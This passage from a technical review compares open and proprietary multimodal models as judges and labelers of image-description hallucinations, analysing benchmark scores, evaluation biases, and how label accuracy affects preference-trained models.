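The 88.8% is for sentences and RLAIF-V's 96.7% is for pairs, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean less accurate labels. Suppose GPT-4 flags three sentences in a description, as it did in the skiing example, and each has an 88.8% chance of being hallucinated. If these chances are independent, there is a 70% chance that all three are hallucinated and a 99.9% chance that at least one is. If the rewritten sentences are true, the corrected description is almost always more faithful than the original. Evaluators comparing the two would accept nearly every pair, although in three pairs out of ten the correction had also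 removed something true.

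## Open and proprietary judges tested on the same human-labelled responses

A judge's score depends on which pairs of responses it judges. Suppose judge A ranks 95% of easy pairs and 70% of hard pairs correctly, while judge B ranks 90% and 60% correctly. If half of A's test pairs are hard, A scores 82.5%. If only a fifth of B's are hard, B scores 84% and looks better, although it is worse on both kinds of pair. A fair comparison therefore uses the same pairs and human labels for every judge.

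Several benchmarks test open and proprietary judges on the same human-labelled responses. In most, a model sees an image, a prompt and two responses and picks the better response, so guessing would score 50%. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, reports that an early benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, used ordinary image-understanding tasks and had models both score single responses and compare pairs. The models agreed well with people on the comparisons. Later benchmarks are harder, and some include a part directly relevant to hallucination.

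### A benchmark built from open models' mistakes

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,250 response pairs in *VL-RewardBench*. Of these, 749 test hallucination and come from RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and POVID. To find difficult pairs, the team had four small open models judge every pair three times and kept only those that all four got wrong.

Graduate students then checked the 3,785 pairs that remained from these and two general datasets. They discarded three-quarters because the original label was wrong, both responses were incorrect, or the pair was ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable. So when all four small models contradicted a dataset's label, the label was often doubtful. On a sample of 100 pairs, agreement between the checkers averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

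The scores on the hallucination pairs are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced all of these:

| Judge | Weights | Hallucination pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 67.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Proprietary | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Open | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 55.0% |
| Molmo 72B | Open | 42.3% |
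| GPT-4o-mini | Proprietary | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Open | 32.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Open | 19.1% |

The best proprietary judges were well ahead, but the benchmark exaggerates their lead. Its pairs were chosen because open models got them wrong, and Qwen2-VL 7B was itself one of the four models used to choose them. If the team had filtered with GPT-4o and Gemini instead, those two would have done badly. The filtering also makes the scores a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary labeling. On randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%.

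### Judging without that filter

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 pairs, which were not selected based on judges' failures. Three experts judged each of the long general responses, and existing answer keys supplied the labels for the short questions.

| Category | Pairs | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
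| General correctness | 623 | 60.0% | 62.6% to 63.5% |
| General preference | 654 | 68.4% | 67.7% to 69.0% |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | 77.1% | 85.6% to 87.2% |
| Specialist knowledge | 630 | 61.2% | 66.3% to 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 514 | 56.3% | 67.6% to 68.9% |
| Coding | 582 | 53.1% | 55.5% to 65.1% |

General correctness is the closest category to hallucination. Each pair has one correct response and one with a factual, visual or reasoning error, and most of the responses are long captions. The open model trailed the proprietary models by at most 3.5 points, which could be due to chance with 623 pairs. But all four judges scored only 10 to 14 points above guessing. The proprietary models were clearly better on short visual questions and mathematics.

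The task also differs from hallucination labeling in that a vague but faithful caption can count as incorrect, because the experts had instructions to treat major omissions as errors. They also had instructions to ignore ambiguous details. The two instructions helped all three experts agree more often on whether a response was correct, and the rate of agreement rose from 61% to 75%.

### The standing in 2026

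*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared newer judges on these benchmarks, on the 170 human-ranked pairs from MM-RLHF, and on a new test called MR²Bench-Image. For the new test, people ranked responses from eight models to 240 questions from real users. The judge must pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF pairs | MR²Bench-Image |
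|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% | 71.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| Molmo2 8B (open) | 68.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (open) | 67.1% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 60.8% |
| InternVL3 78B (open) | 61.9% | 75.7% | 81.8% | 65.0% |

The first column averages VL-RewardBench's three parts (general, hallucination and reasoning), so it does not isolate hallucination. On that average, the best open judge was 8.6 points behind the best proprietary one in 2024 and 6.6 points behind in 2026. The best open judge had 90 billion parameters in 2024 and 8 billion in 2026. Qwen3-VL 32B is within four points of the best proprietary judge on Multimodal RewardBench, and both it and InternVL3 lead on the MM-RLHF pairs.

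On MR²Bench-Image, by contrast, GPT-5 is 22 points ahead of the best open judge. On the 80 questions about visual content, it scores 80.0%, while no general-purpose open model exceeds 48.8%. GPT-5 may have an unfair advantage, since it wrote some of the candidate responses and may rate its own style more highly. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote none of the responses and still outscores every open judge, though by a much smaller margin.

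Small differences in these tables mean little, because the scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained to judge, on the MM-RLHF pairs. It got 45% right when it scored responses one at a time and 35% when it compared them. Yang, Ma and colleagues report 77.6% for the same model on the same benchmark. That difference is larger than any gap between open and proprietary judges in the table.

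GPT-5's score of 64.6% on Multimodal RewardBench is also suspicious, since GPT-4o scored 71.5% in the original test. The released benchmark has 4,711 pairs, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), because a license prevented the release of 500 pairs about hateful memes. Leaving those out would raise GPT-4o's score to about 73%, which makes GPT-5's result harder to explain.

Open judges are more sensitive than proprietary ones to how responses are presented. On MR²Bench-Image, Yang, Ma and colleagues compared judging all six possible pairs and counting wins with showing all four responses at once. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by 0.4 points between the two procedures. Showing all four responses at once lowered InternVL3 78B's score from 65.0% to 52.1% but raised Qwen3-VL 32B's from 60.8% to 67.5%. A team that labels with an open model therefore needs to test its own prompt and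 procedure, because the model's benchmark score may not apply.

### Open models trained to judge

The judges in the 2026 table are general-purpose models. Training an open model specifically to judge can greatly improve its judgments, but the training labels sometimes come from a proprietary model.

LLaVA-Critic is LLaVA-OneVision 7B with further training on examples of judging. Li, Wei and colleagues group it with work that relies on preferences from AI models such as GPT-4V, so although its weights are open, it learned to judge at least partly from other models. The training raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 14.7 points, to 52.9%, when the model scored each response separately, but by only 9.2 points when it compared two responses directly. On the hallucination pairs, separate scoring was 9.1 points more accurate than comparison, which fits the idea that open models do better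 with simpler questions.

MM-RLHF-Reward-7B learned from people instead. For this model, Zhang and colleagues used their annotators' rankings and written reasons, and trained it to write a critique of each response before scoring it. The reasons were too brief to work well as training text, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions not to add new content. On the 170 MM-RLHF pairs, the results were:

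| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% |
| 7B model trained on human rankings only | 75% |
| Same, with critiques based on the annotators' own reasons | 79% |
| Same, with critiques based on reasons expanded by GPT-4o | 85% |
| Same, but given the human critiques at test time | 93% |

With human rankings alone, a 7B model matched GPT-4o here, and GPT-4o's rewriting added six points, or about ten pairs. The last row suggests that the model's main weakness is finding errors rather than turning a correct critique into a score.

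However, the test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the finished model scored 50.5%, which is no better than guessing and 17 points below GPT-4o. It apparently learned one group of annotators' preferences on one kind of material more than it learned to detect hallucinations.

Later open judges have done much better on VL-RewardBench as a whole. Yang, Ma and colleagues list the 7B model from *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) at 69.0%, averaged over the benchmark's three parts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had led in 2024 with 62.5%. *Skywork-VL Reward* itself treats GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 as upper-bound references for its model. The open model in *Omni-Reward* (2025) scored 71.3% on general correctness in Multimodal RewardBench, almost nine points above GPT-4o, but it was about ten points worse at predicting which of two equally correct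 responses people prefer.

The highest VL-RewardBench score in the comparison by Yang, Ma and colleagues belongs to their own judge, a version of Molmo2 4B trained on 436,000 preference samples from ten datasets. It reads all the responses in one pass and gives each a score. Its results before and after training make it doubtful that it has become a better judge in general:

| Benchmark | Molmo2 4B | After training on 436,000 samples |
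|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 59.6% | 82.2% |
| MM-RLHF pairs | 73.5% | 92.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.8% | 73.2% |
| MR²Bench-Image | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The model improved by 23 points on VL-RewardBench and by less than one on MR²Bench-Image, whose questions came from users of a demonstration site. One possible reason is that VL-RewardBench took its hallucination pairs from public training datasets, so a judge trained on those datasets may have seen the same pairs or very similar ones. The same concern applies to any recent open judge trained on RLAIF-V, RLHF-V or POVID. High scores on VL-RewardBench are therefore weak evidence that open judges have overtaken proprietary ones at detecting hallucinations in new responses.

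### Checking single claims

All of these benchmarks test judgments of whole responses, and a model that is bad at those may still be good at the yes/no checks that RLAIF-V uses. LLaVA 1.5 13B scored 51.8% on Multimodal RewardBench's short visual questions, barely better than guessing, but the 7B version answers about 90% of POPE's easiest yes/no questions correctly. The 13B model can presumably see most of what the questions are about, but it can't use that information when it has to compare two answers and choose the better one.

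There are few direct comparisons on smaller units of text. In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (2024), models classified each sentence of a response by whether it contained a hallucination. GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.2 and GPT-4o 79.6, and a detector fine-tuned for the task scored between them. This suggests that a specialized detector could compete with the proprietary models of 2024, but it is weak evidence about newer models.

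For particular kinds of error, the best recent evidence comes from questions and not from judging. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) asked models about objects across several images:

| Question type | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of four small Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 78.4% | 75.4% | 67.5% |
| Counting | 49.1% | 57.5% | 28.0% |
| Attribute | 57.8% | 57.9% | 41.9% |
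| Position | 67.1% | 66.6% | 61.1% |

The gap is widest for counting, at almost 30 points, and narrowest for position, at 6. The open models have at most 7 billion parameters and are older than the proprietary ones, so a larger open labeler would probably do better. A labeler that checks claims about a single image also has an easier task. But a model that can't count objects in an image is unlikely to notice when a response gets the number wrong.

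VL-RewardBench classifies errors too, but its categories are coarser. Its "recognition" category covers text, positions, scenes and faces, and Qwen2-VL 7B misjudged 80.9% of those pairs. The 72B version did better than the 7B on counting pairs, misjudging 55.9% rather than 74.1%, but this was still worse than random guessing. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object exists.

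Li, Wei and colleagues conclude from such figures that models judge basic perception worse than reasoning, on which their average error rate was 41.8%. The comparison is unfair because only the perception pairs went through a filter that kept those small models had misjudged. GPT-4o also drafted the labels for the reasoning pairs before people checked them, and this may have raised its score of 70.5% on those pairs.

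Proprietary judges still appear to lead on reasoning. On the 80 reasoning questions in MR²Bench-Image, GPT-5 picked the best response 87.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.5%, compared with 68.8% for InternVL3 78B. With so few questions, only GPT-5's lead over InternVL3 is clear.

There is less evidence about misread text than about any other type of error. When Mickus and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to search for errors in the SHEEP responses, it reported misread text and miscounts much less often than invented or misdescribed things. In a later test, Gemma gave each response one of six labels, including "no hallucination", and its label counted as correct if any of the three annotators had chosen it. Even by this lenient standard, it was right for only 46% to 57% of the responses from each of five models, and for 66% of the errors that people had written. All ten judges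 the team compared are open, so the test doesn't show whether a proprietary model would have done better.

### Whether judges make the same mistakes

Two equally accurate judges can catch each other's errors only if they fail on different pairs. There appears to be no published pair-by-pair count of how often an open judge, a proprietary judge and people agree about hallucination. Indirect evidence suggests that the judges' errors overlap a good deal.

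The strongest sign that judges share errors is that some do worse than guessing on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.5% on the hallucination pairs, so something in the wrong responses led it to prefer them, as it had led the four small open models that selected the pairs. GPT-4o-mini got about 491 of the 749 pairs wrong and Qwen2-VL 72B about 503, so both must have got at least 245 of the same pairs wrong. These pairs are unusually hard, so the overlap would be a much smaller share of an ordinary dataset.

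Taking a majority vote of several answers removes random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. With five votes instead of one, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL 72B and by 2.6 points for Molmo 72B. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 62.7% with seven votes, so more of its errors seem to have been random than those of the open models.

The stronger proprietary judges make some of the same mistakes, though fewer. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on 27.5% of the hallucination pairs that the small models got wrong, while the Gemini models failed on less than 5% of randomly sampled pairs. Part of that increase comes from pairs that are hard for any judge.

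*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a more recent comparison, reports only total scores. It used Qwen3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini to grade the same answers from ten models to questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. The same model came first under both judges, and no model's two scores differed by more than 4.55 points. This doesn't show that the judges agreed on individual answers. If Qwen3.5-Flash alone accepted 5% of all answers and GPT-5.4-mini alone accepted another 5%, they would disagree on one answer in ten but produce identical totals.

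The largest change occurred because GPT-5.4-mini was stricter than Qwen3.5-Flash about a type of answer that one model often gave. That model correctly answered that the object in the question wasn't there, but then described the position of a different object or of the missing one. In preference data, such a disagreement could determine whether training rewards a model for correcting a false premise and then guessing anyway.

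## Whether the benchmarks favour one source of labels

If a benchmark's judge misses the same errors as the labeler, the benchmark will overstate how much the labels helped. Suppose a labeler always misses wrong positions. The model trained on its labels may stop mentioning cats that aren't in the image but still wrongly say that the ball is on the table. A test that checks only which objects a response names would then give the model a perfect score.

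### How each test decides what is false

| Test | Evidence | Judge | Overlap with training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | COCO's labels for 80 kinds of object | Comparison with the labels | RLAIF-V trains partly on COCO photographs, and LLaVA-RLHF's reward model read COCO captions |
| MMHal-Bench | A human-written answer and a list of objects | Text-only GPT-4 | GPT-4 labeled HA-DPO's data, and GPT-4V labeled VLFeedback |
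| MHumanEval | The photograph | People | People also wrote RLHF-V's corrections, for the same team |
| AMBER, yes/no part | Annotations of objects, attributes and relations | Comparison with the answer key | RLAIF-V's labeler also answers yes/no questions |
| HA-DPO's sentence test | Visual Genome annotations and added facts | Text-only GPT-4 | HA-DPO's labels have the same judge and image source |

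HA-DPO's sentence test overlaps most with the training data. Zhao and colleagues kept the test's 200 photographs out of training, but GPT-4 judges the training and test sentences with nearly the same prompt. In one test example, GPT-4 rejects a sentence about a bustling street with bicycles because the annotations mention neither. HA-DPO's training pairs had already discouraged the model from mentioning things that annotators left out. The gains were small, and part of them could therefore come from learning what Visual Genome's annotators tend to write down, although the added facts reduce this problem.

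Object HalBench favours labels that are accurate mainly about objects. Han and colleagues' self-labelled LLaVA 1.5, whose labels were more accurate about objects than about anything else, improved far more on this test than on MMHal-Bench. Labels from small open models therefore probably look better on Object HalBench than they would on a test that covered every type of error.

MHumanEval could favor human corrections in a similar way, but its results don't show such a bias. The RLHF-V team designed it, and the error types it reports separately (objects, positions and numbers) are the three that annotators corrected most often in the training data. However, the hallucination rate fell by 19 points with RLHF-V's human corrections and by 23 points when LLaVA 1.5 trained on open-model labels.

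### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4's ratings on MMHal-Bench run from 0 to 6, and a rating below 3 counts as a hallucination. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not detect hallucinations reliably because the written information about each image was incomplete. They had people judge the responses instead. In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts, so one can compare the two judges on models that appear in both papers:

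| Model | Hallucinated responses out of 96, people as judges | Same, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 63 | 60 |
| RLHF-V 13B | 50 | 49 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 50 | 37 |
| GPT-4V | 30 | 27 |

GPT-4 and human judges nearly agree on three of the models, but GPT-4 found 13 fewer hallucinated responses from Qwen-VL-Chat than people did. The two papers may have sampled different responses, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A bias in GPT-4 toward models trained on GPT-4V's labels can't explain it either, because Qwen-VL-Chat wasn't trained on them.

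However, Silkie is built on Qwen-VL-Chat and probably benefits from the same leniency. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 31 of its 96 MMHal-Bench responses, while people found them in 79 of its 146 MHumanEval responses, which cover the same 96 questions and 50 descriptions. If GPT-4's count were right, the other 48 responses with hallucinations would all have to be among the 50 descriptions. The same subtraction with human counts gives 39 of 50 for the untrained Qwen-VL-Chat, and Silkie does better than that model on Object HalBench, so GPT-4 probably missed some of Silkie's errors. Silkie's 19-point lead over RLHF-V on GPT-4's version of MMHal-Bench is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4V's labels are better than human ones.

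Yu and colleagues built **RefoMB** to give GPT-4 better information about the images. It has 120 images with three prompts each. GPT-4V described every image in response to six prompts, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions into a draft. People then corrected and extended the draft over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students verified it. The finished descriptions average 706 words. GPT-4 uses them to judge which of two responses, the tested model's or GPT-4V's, contains fewer hallucinations and which is better overall.

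Yu and colleagues considered using GPT-4V as the judge, since it could look at the image directly. They decided against it because GPT-4V hallucinates and, in their experience, is often wrong about which objects are present and how many there are. The same objection applies to using GPT-4V as a labeler.

The detailed descriptions probably help. The annotator who checked GPT-4's verdicts for Yu and colleagues accepted 96 out of 100 on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the annotator saw each verdict before judging it, which may have raised both figures. *PVFH-Bench* used a stricter check, in which people graded 200 responses without seeing Qwen3.5-Flash's grades. Their grades matched the model's 95.5% of the time, though most of the benchmark's questions are about whether an object is present, which is easier to grade.

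RefoMB's results show little sign that its judge, GPT-4, favours models trained on GPT-4V's labels. On the 99 development prompts, Silkie's win rate for faithfulness was 38.9%, slightly below the 40.9% of Qwen-VL-Chat, the model it was trained from. RLAIF-V raised LLaVA 1.5's win rate from 36.9% to 47.2%, but RefoMB and RLAIF-V's labels both judge faithfulness by counting false statements. The VLFeedback labels used to train Silkie also reward helpfulness, and Silkie's overall win rate was 21.2%, compared with 17.7% for Qwen-VL-Chat.

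### Tests that rely on answer keys

Tests with fixed answers avoid the problem of an unreliable judge, but they have weaknesses of their own. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, ran several benchmarks on 20 versions of nine open models. They compared each benchmark's scores with human judgments of the same responses, then reworded the prompts and ran the benchmark again. The figures are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores match perfectly up to scale:

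| Test | With human judgments | With the reworded test |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| AMBER, yes/no part | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| AMBER, descriptions | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The yes/no tests agree best with people but are the most sensitive to wording. These tests were reworded by negating the question, which flipped the correct answer. Qwen-VL 7B's accuracy on POPE then fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered yes only 2.1% of the time. Some of this drop is probably due to confusion about negation, which is unrelated to seeing the image. But preference training can also change how readily a model says no, so a gain on one form of the question might not carry over to another.

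When Yan and colleagues changed the prompt "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", the length of some models' responses changed a great deal, and the number of hallucinations changed with it. Object HalBench reduces this problem by using eight different prompts.

The answer keys also contain mistakes. Yan and colleagues judged 84% of the POPE items they sampled to be valid, and 90% of AMBER's yes/no items. *RePOPE* (2025) relabeled POPE's images and found that the errors were unevenly spread across POPE's subsets and that correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models. A one-point gain on POPE, such as LLaVA 1.5's with HA-DPO, is therefore hard to interpret. Newer tests can be more accurate. In *PVFH-Bench*, a manual check confirmed 95.3% of the labels for present objects and 99.1% for absent ones.

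Models can also do well on yes/no questions and still hallucinate in free-form responses. *REVAL* (2025) found that most models answered over 70% of yes/no questions about objects correctly. On free-form questions about existence from HQH, a benchmark that Yan and colleagues built, the average hallucination rate was above 60%. Researchers still rely on the older tests. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses POPE and CHAIR, the object-matching measure behind Object HalBench, along with several tests that GPT-4 grades.

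### One method, different verdicts

HA-DPO shows how much the choice of test matters. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested it again, as did three other teams. All the results below are for LLaVA 1.5 7B:

| Test | Before | After | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random objects, accuracy | 89.6% | 90.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
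| Hallucinated sentences | 36.7% | 34.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| MHumanEval, response-level rate | 67.1% | 53.4% | Yu and colleagues |
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 54.5% | 39.9% | Yu and colleagues |
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 55.7% | 54.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| AMBER descriptions, hallucination rate | 35.1% | 29.9% | Fu, Xie and colleagues |
| AMBER descriptions, hallucination rate | 34.7% | 35.6% | Yang and colleagues |
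| MMHal-Bench, average rating | 2.42 | 2.24 | Li and colleagues |
| MMHal-Bench, average rating | 2.01 | 1.89 | Yang and colleagues |
| MMHal-Bench, average rating | 1.86 | 1.98 | Yu and colleagues |

HA-DPO improves the model on POPE and Object HalBench but makes it worse in two of the three MMHal-Bench tests. This may be partly because HA-DPO's training data comes from detailed descriptions, while MMHal-Bench consists mostly of short questions on varied topics.

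The MMHal-Bench results are also very noisy. The three teams' ratings for the untrained model differ by up to 0.56 points, so ratings from different papers are not comparable. That difference is three times the drop of 0.18 that Li and colleagues measured. Over 96 questions, their drop amounts to about 17 rating points, roughly the effect of four responses going from a 5 to a 1.

The HA-DPO model was trained on GPT-4's labels, but it improved more clearly in human evaluation than in GPT-4's. If judges favored labels from their own source, we would expect the opposite. In the human evaluation on MHumanEval, the number of hallucinated responses fell from 98 to 78. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model improved only slightly on HA-DPO's own sentence test, and its ratings on MMHal-Bench fell in two of the three tests.

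### Fewer errors or fewer statements

A model can also improve its score on most of these tests by saying less. If a response makes $n$ independent claims and each is false with probability $p$, the chance of at least one hallucination is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each claim independently has a probability $p = 0.06$ of being hallucinated, a model that makes ten claims per response has a response-level hallucination rate of 46%, while an equally accurate model that makes five has a rate of 27%. The mention-level rate would be 6% for both, but a model can lower that rate too by leaving out the objects it is least sure about.

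LRV, an open model whose training limits the length of its responses, is a clear example. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 32.3% for LRV on Object HalBench, compared with 50.5% for Muffin. Yet people found hallucinations in 82.9% of LRV's MHumanEval responses and 74.7% of Muffin's. LRV's responses were also less informative, and it scored 47.3 for detailed description on LLaVA-Bench, compared with Muffin's 79.7.

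AMBER's description test makes this easier to detect because it also reports the share of annotated objects that a model mentions. Yang and colleagues compiled results for all three sources of labels:

| Model | Source of labels | Objects mentioned | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | None | 51.6% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | People, rankings | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| mDPO 7B | GPT-4V | 52.4% | 24.5% |
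| OPA-DPO 7B | GPT-4V, corrections | 47.9% | 11.6% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT | 50.4% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | None | 51.9% | 31.8% |
| RLHF-V 13B | People, corrections | 46.1% | 25.1% |
| HSA-DPO 13B | GPT-4 and GPT-4V | 47.3% | 13.4% |

The format of the labels seems to matter more than who produced them. The three models trained on corrections (RLHF-V, OPA-DPO and HSA-DPO) mention the fewest objects, whether the corrections came from people or from models. RLAIF-V, which balances the length of the two responses in a pair, loses only about one point of coverage. However, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V started from other base models, so the untrained rows don't show how those two scored before training.

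Lower coverage doesn't explain most of the improvement. OPA-DPO's model mentions 7% fewer of the annotated objects than the original. If it had simply made 7% fewer statements at random, the formula above implies that its hallucination rate would have fallen from 34.7% to about 33%, not to 11.6%. Omissions could explain more of the fall than this, since coverage doesn't count attributes, positions or unannotated objects, and the model may have dropped more of those. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is somewhat conservative and leaves out ambiguous details.

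On yes/no questions, the equivalent of saying less is answering "no" more often. Yang and colleagues found that, on the hardest part of POPE, RLAIF-V raised LLaVA 1.5's precision from 89.1% to 95.0% but lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 81.6%. These figures imply that the trained model answered "yes" for about 4% of the absent objects, down from 10%, but "no" for a third of the present ones, up from a fifth. OPA-DPO, which uses GPT-4V corrections, had almost the same effect.

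Asking for longer responses can reverse a comparison. Fu, Xie and colleagues tested BPO, a training method whose rejected responses contain deliberately inserted errors. With AMBER's usual prompt, 33.5% of the BPO model's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 35.1% of the original LLaVA 1.5's. When the prompt asked for 800 words, the rate was 55.3% for the BPO model and 45.1% for LLaVA 1.5. The BPO model also mentioned more of the objects in the images in both tests, so which model is better depends on how much detail the user wants.

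The results of Fu, Xie and colleagues suggest that a model can hallucinate less without mentioning fewer objects, although they describe the trade-off between coverage and hallucination as inherent. In the 800-word test, their model mentioned 54.7% of the objects, about as many as the original model, and its hallucination rate was 21.4%, less than half the original's. Silkie mentioned more objects than its base model and hallucinated slightly less.

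Fewer hallucinations don't necessarily make a response more useful. On RefoMB's development prompts, the self-labeled OmniLMM had a win rate against GPT-4V of 58.1% for faithfulness but 28.3% overall. LLaVA-NeXT 34B had a lower win rate for faithfulness, 44.4%, but a higher one overall, 35.4%.

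## Whether more accurate labels produce better-trained models

More accurate labels seem to produce better models when researchers change only the labels, but few studies do this. Studies that compare human, GPT-4V and open-model labels usually also use different responses for each, and where the responses come from can matter more than how they were labeled.

### Agreement next to results

In the RLAIF-V project, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on four sets of labels and reported the labels' agreement with humans alongside the results. The agreement figures again count ties in the labeler's favor and probably rest on small samples. The VLFeedback set and the main RLAIF-V set were the same size.

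| Labels | Human agreement | Object HalBench, response-level rate | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level scoring, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% | 86.0 |
| VLFeedback, GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% | 82.6 |
| Claim-level scoring, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% | 78.2 |
| Whole-response scoring, open model | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% | 77.7 |
| No preference training | – | 54.5% | 73.5% | 77.7 |

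Training on the labels that people accepted most often produced the best model, and training on those they accepted least often produced almost no improvement. Between these extremes, people accepted GPT-4V's labels slightly more often than OmniLMM's, but the model trained on GPT-4V's labels hallucinated more on Object HalBench. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the gap of 4.9 points is about 15 descriptions out of 300, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time.

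On AMBER, the model trained on OmniLMM's labels has higher accuracy, while the VLFeedback model, trained on GPT-4V's labels, has higher F1. F1 doesn't count correct answers in one of the two classes of question, so a model can raise its F1 by favoring one answer. The VLFeedback model seems to have done this. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that, after training, correct answers in the class that F1 counts rose from 46% to 65% of all questions, while correct answers in the other class fell from 27% to 8%. Its overall accuracy fell slightly, so its higher F1 is a poor reason to prefer GPT-4V's labels.

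The size of each improvement is more informative than the order. Suppose people saw no difference between the two responses in a quarter of the pairs from every source. One can then subtract the share of wrong labels from the share of right ones and compare the result with the fall in the hallucination rate:

| Labels | Right minus wrong labels | Fall on Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level scoring, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 68 points | 33.9 points |
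| VLFeedback, GPT-4V | 60 points | 16.6 points |
| Claim-level scoring, OmniLMM 12B | 55 points | 21.5 points |
| Whole-response scoring, open model | 8 points | 1.4 points |

Among the open-model labels, sets with a larger surplus of right labels over wrong ones produced larger improvements. VLFeedback has almost nine-tenths of LLaVA-NeXT's surplus but produced only half the improvement. Ties are probably rarer in VLFeedback, which would make this shortfall larger.

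This is probably because VLFeedback differs from the other sets in much more than its labeler. Twelve models wrote its responses, whereas the RLAIF-V method labels responses from the model being trained. VLFeedback also uses different prompts, and GPT-4V scored its responses for helpfulness as well as faithfulness. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-4V is a worse labeler than LLaVA-NeXT.

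VLFeedback's gain was also modest in a separate result that Fu and colleagues list for LLaVA 1.5 7B on CHAIR, the measure behind Object HalBench. Training on VLFeedback lowered the hallucination rate from 51.2% to 40.3%, while training on the much smaller HA-DPO dataset lowered it to 37.2%.

### When only the labeling changes

Other comparisons in the RLAIF-V paper keep the source of the responses fixed. One compares whole-response scoring with claim-level scoring, which differ only in how the labeler evaluates a response. Training on whole-response labels should change the model very little, because those labels may be hardly better than guesses and random labels cancel out in DPO. As expected, both AMBER figures after training match the untrained model's to the first decimal.

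Replacing LLaVA-NeXT with the smaller OmniLMM as the labeler raised the trained model's hallucination rate from 20.6% to 33.0%. If the test descriptions are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The human check distinguished the two labelers less clearly, because their agreement figures may differ by only two pairs out of 30. Training a model on the labels may therefore be a more sensitive test of them than asking people to approve a few dozen pairs. However, training runs vary, and each rate probably comes from a single run.

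The cleanest test changes only the scoring rule: the labels depend on either the number of rejected claims or their share of all claims. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on both:

| Scoring rule | Human agreement | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims rejected | 83.3% | 27.1% | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| Number of claims rejected | 96.7% | 13.3% | 41.8% | 79.9% |

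Basing preference labels on error counts halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench. On MHumanEval, where people judge the responses, it reduced the number of responses with a hallucination from 78 to 61 out of 146. The labeler and its verdicts were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that better preference labels can produce a better model.

Other 13-point gains in agreement would not necessarily help as much. The share rule makes systematic errors, because a response can improve its score by adding true claims. This may have taught the model to write longer descriptions, which have more room for mistakes. Yu and colleagues don't report the length of the two models' responses, so some of the difference between the models may come from this particular bias.

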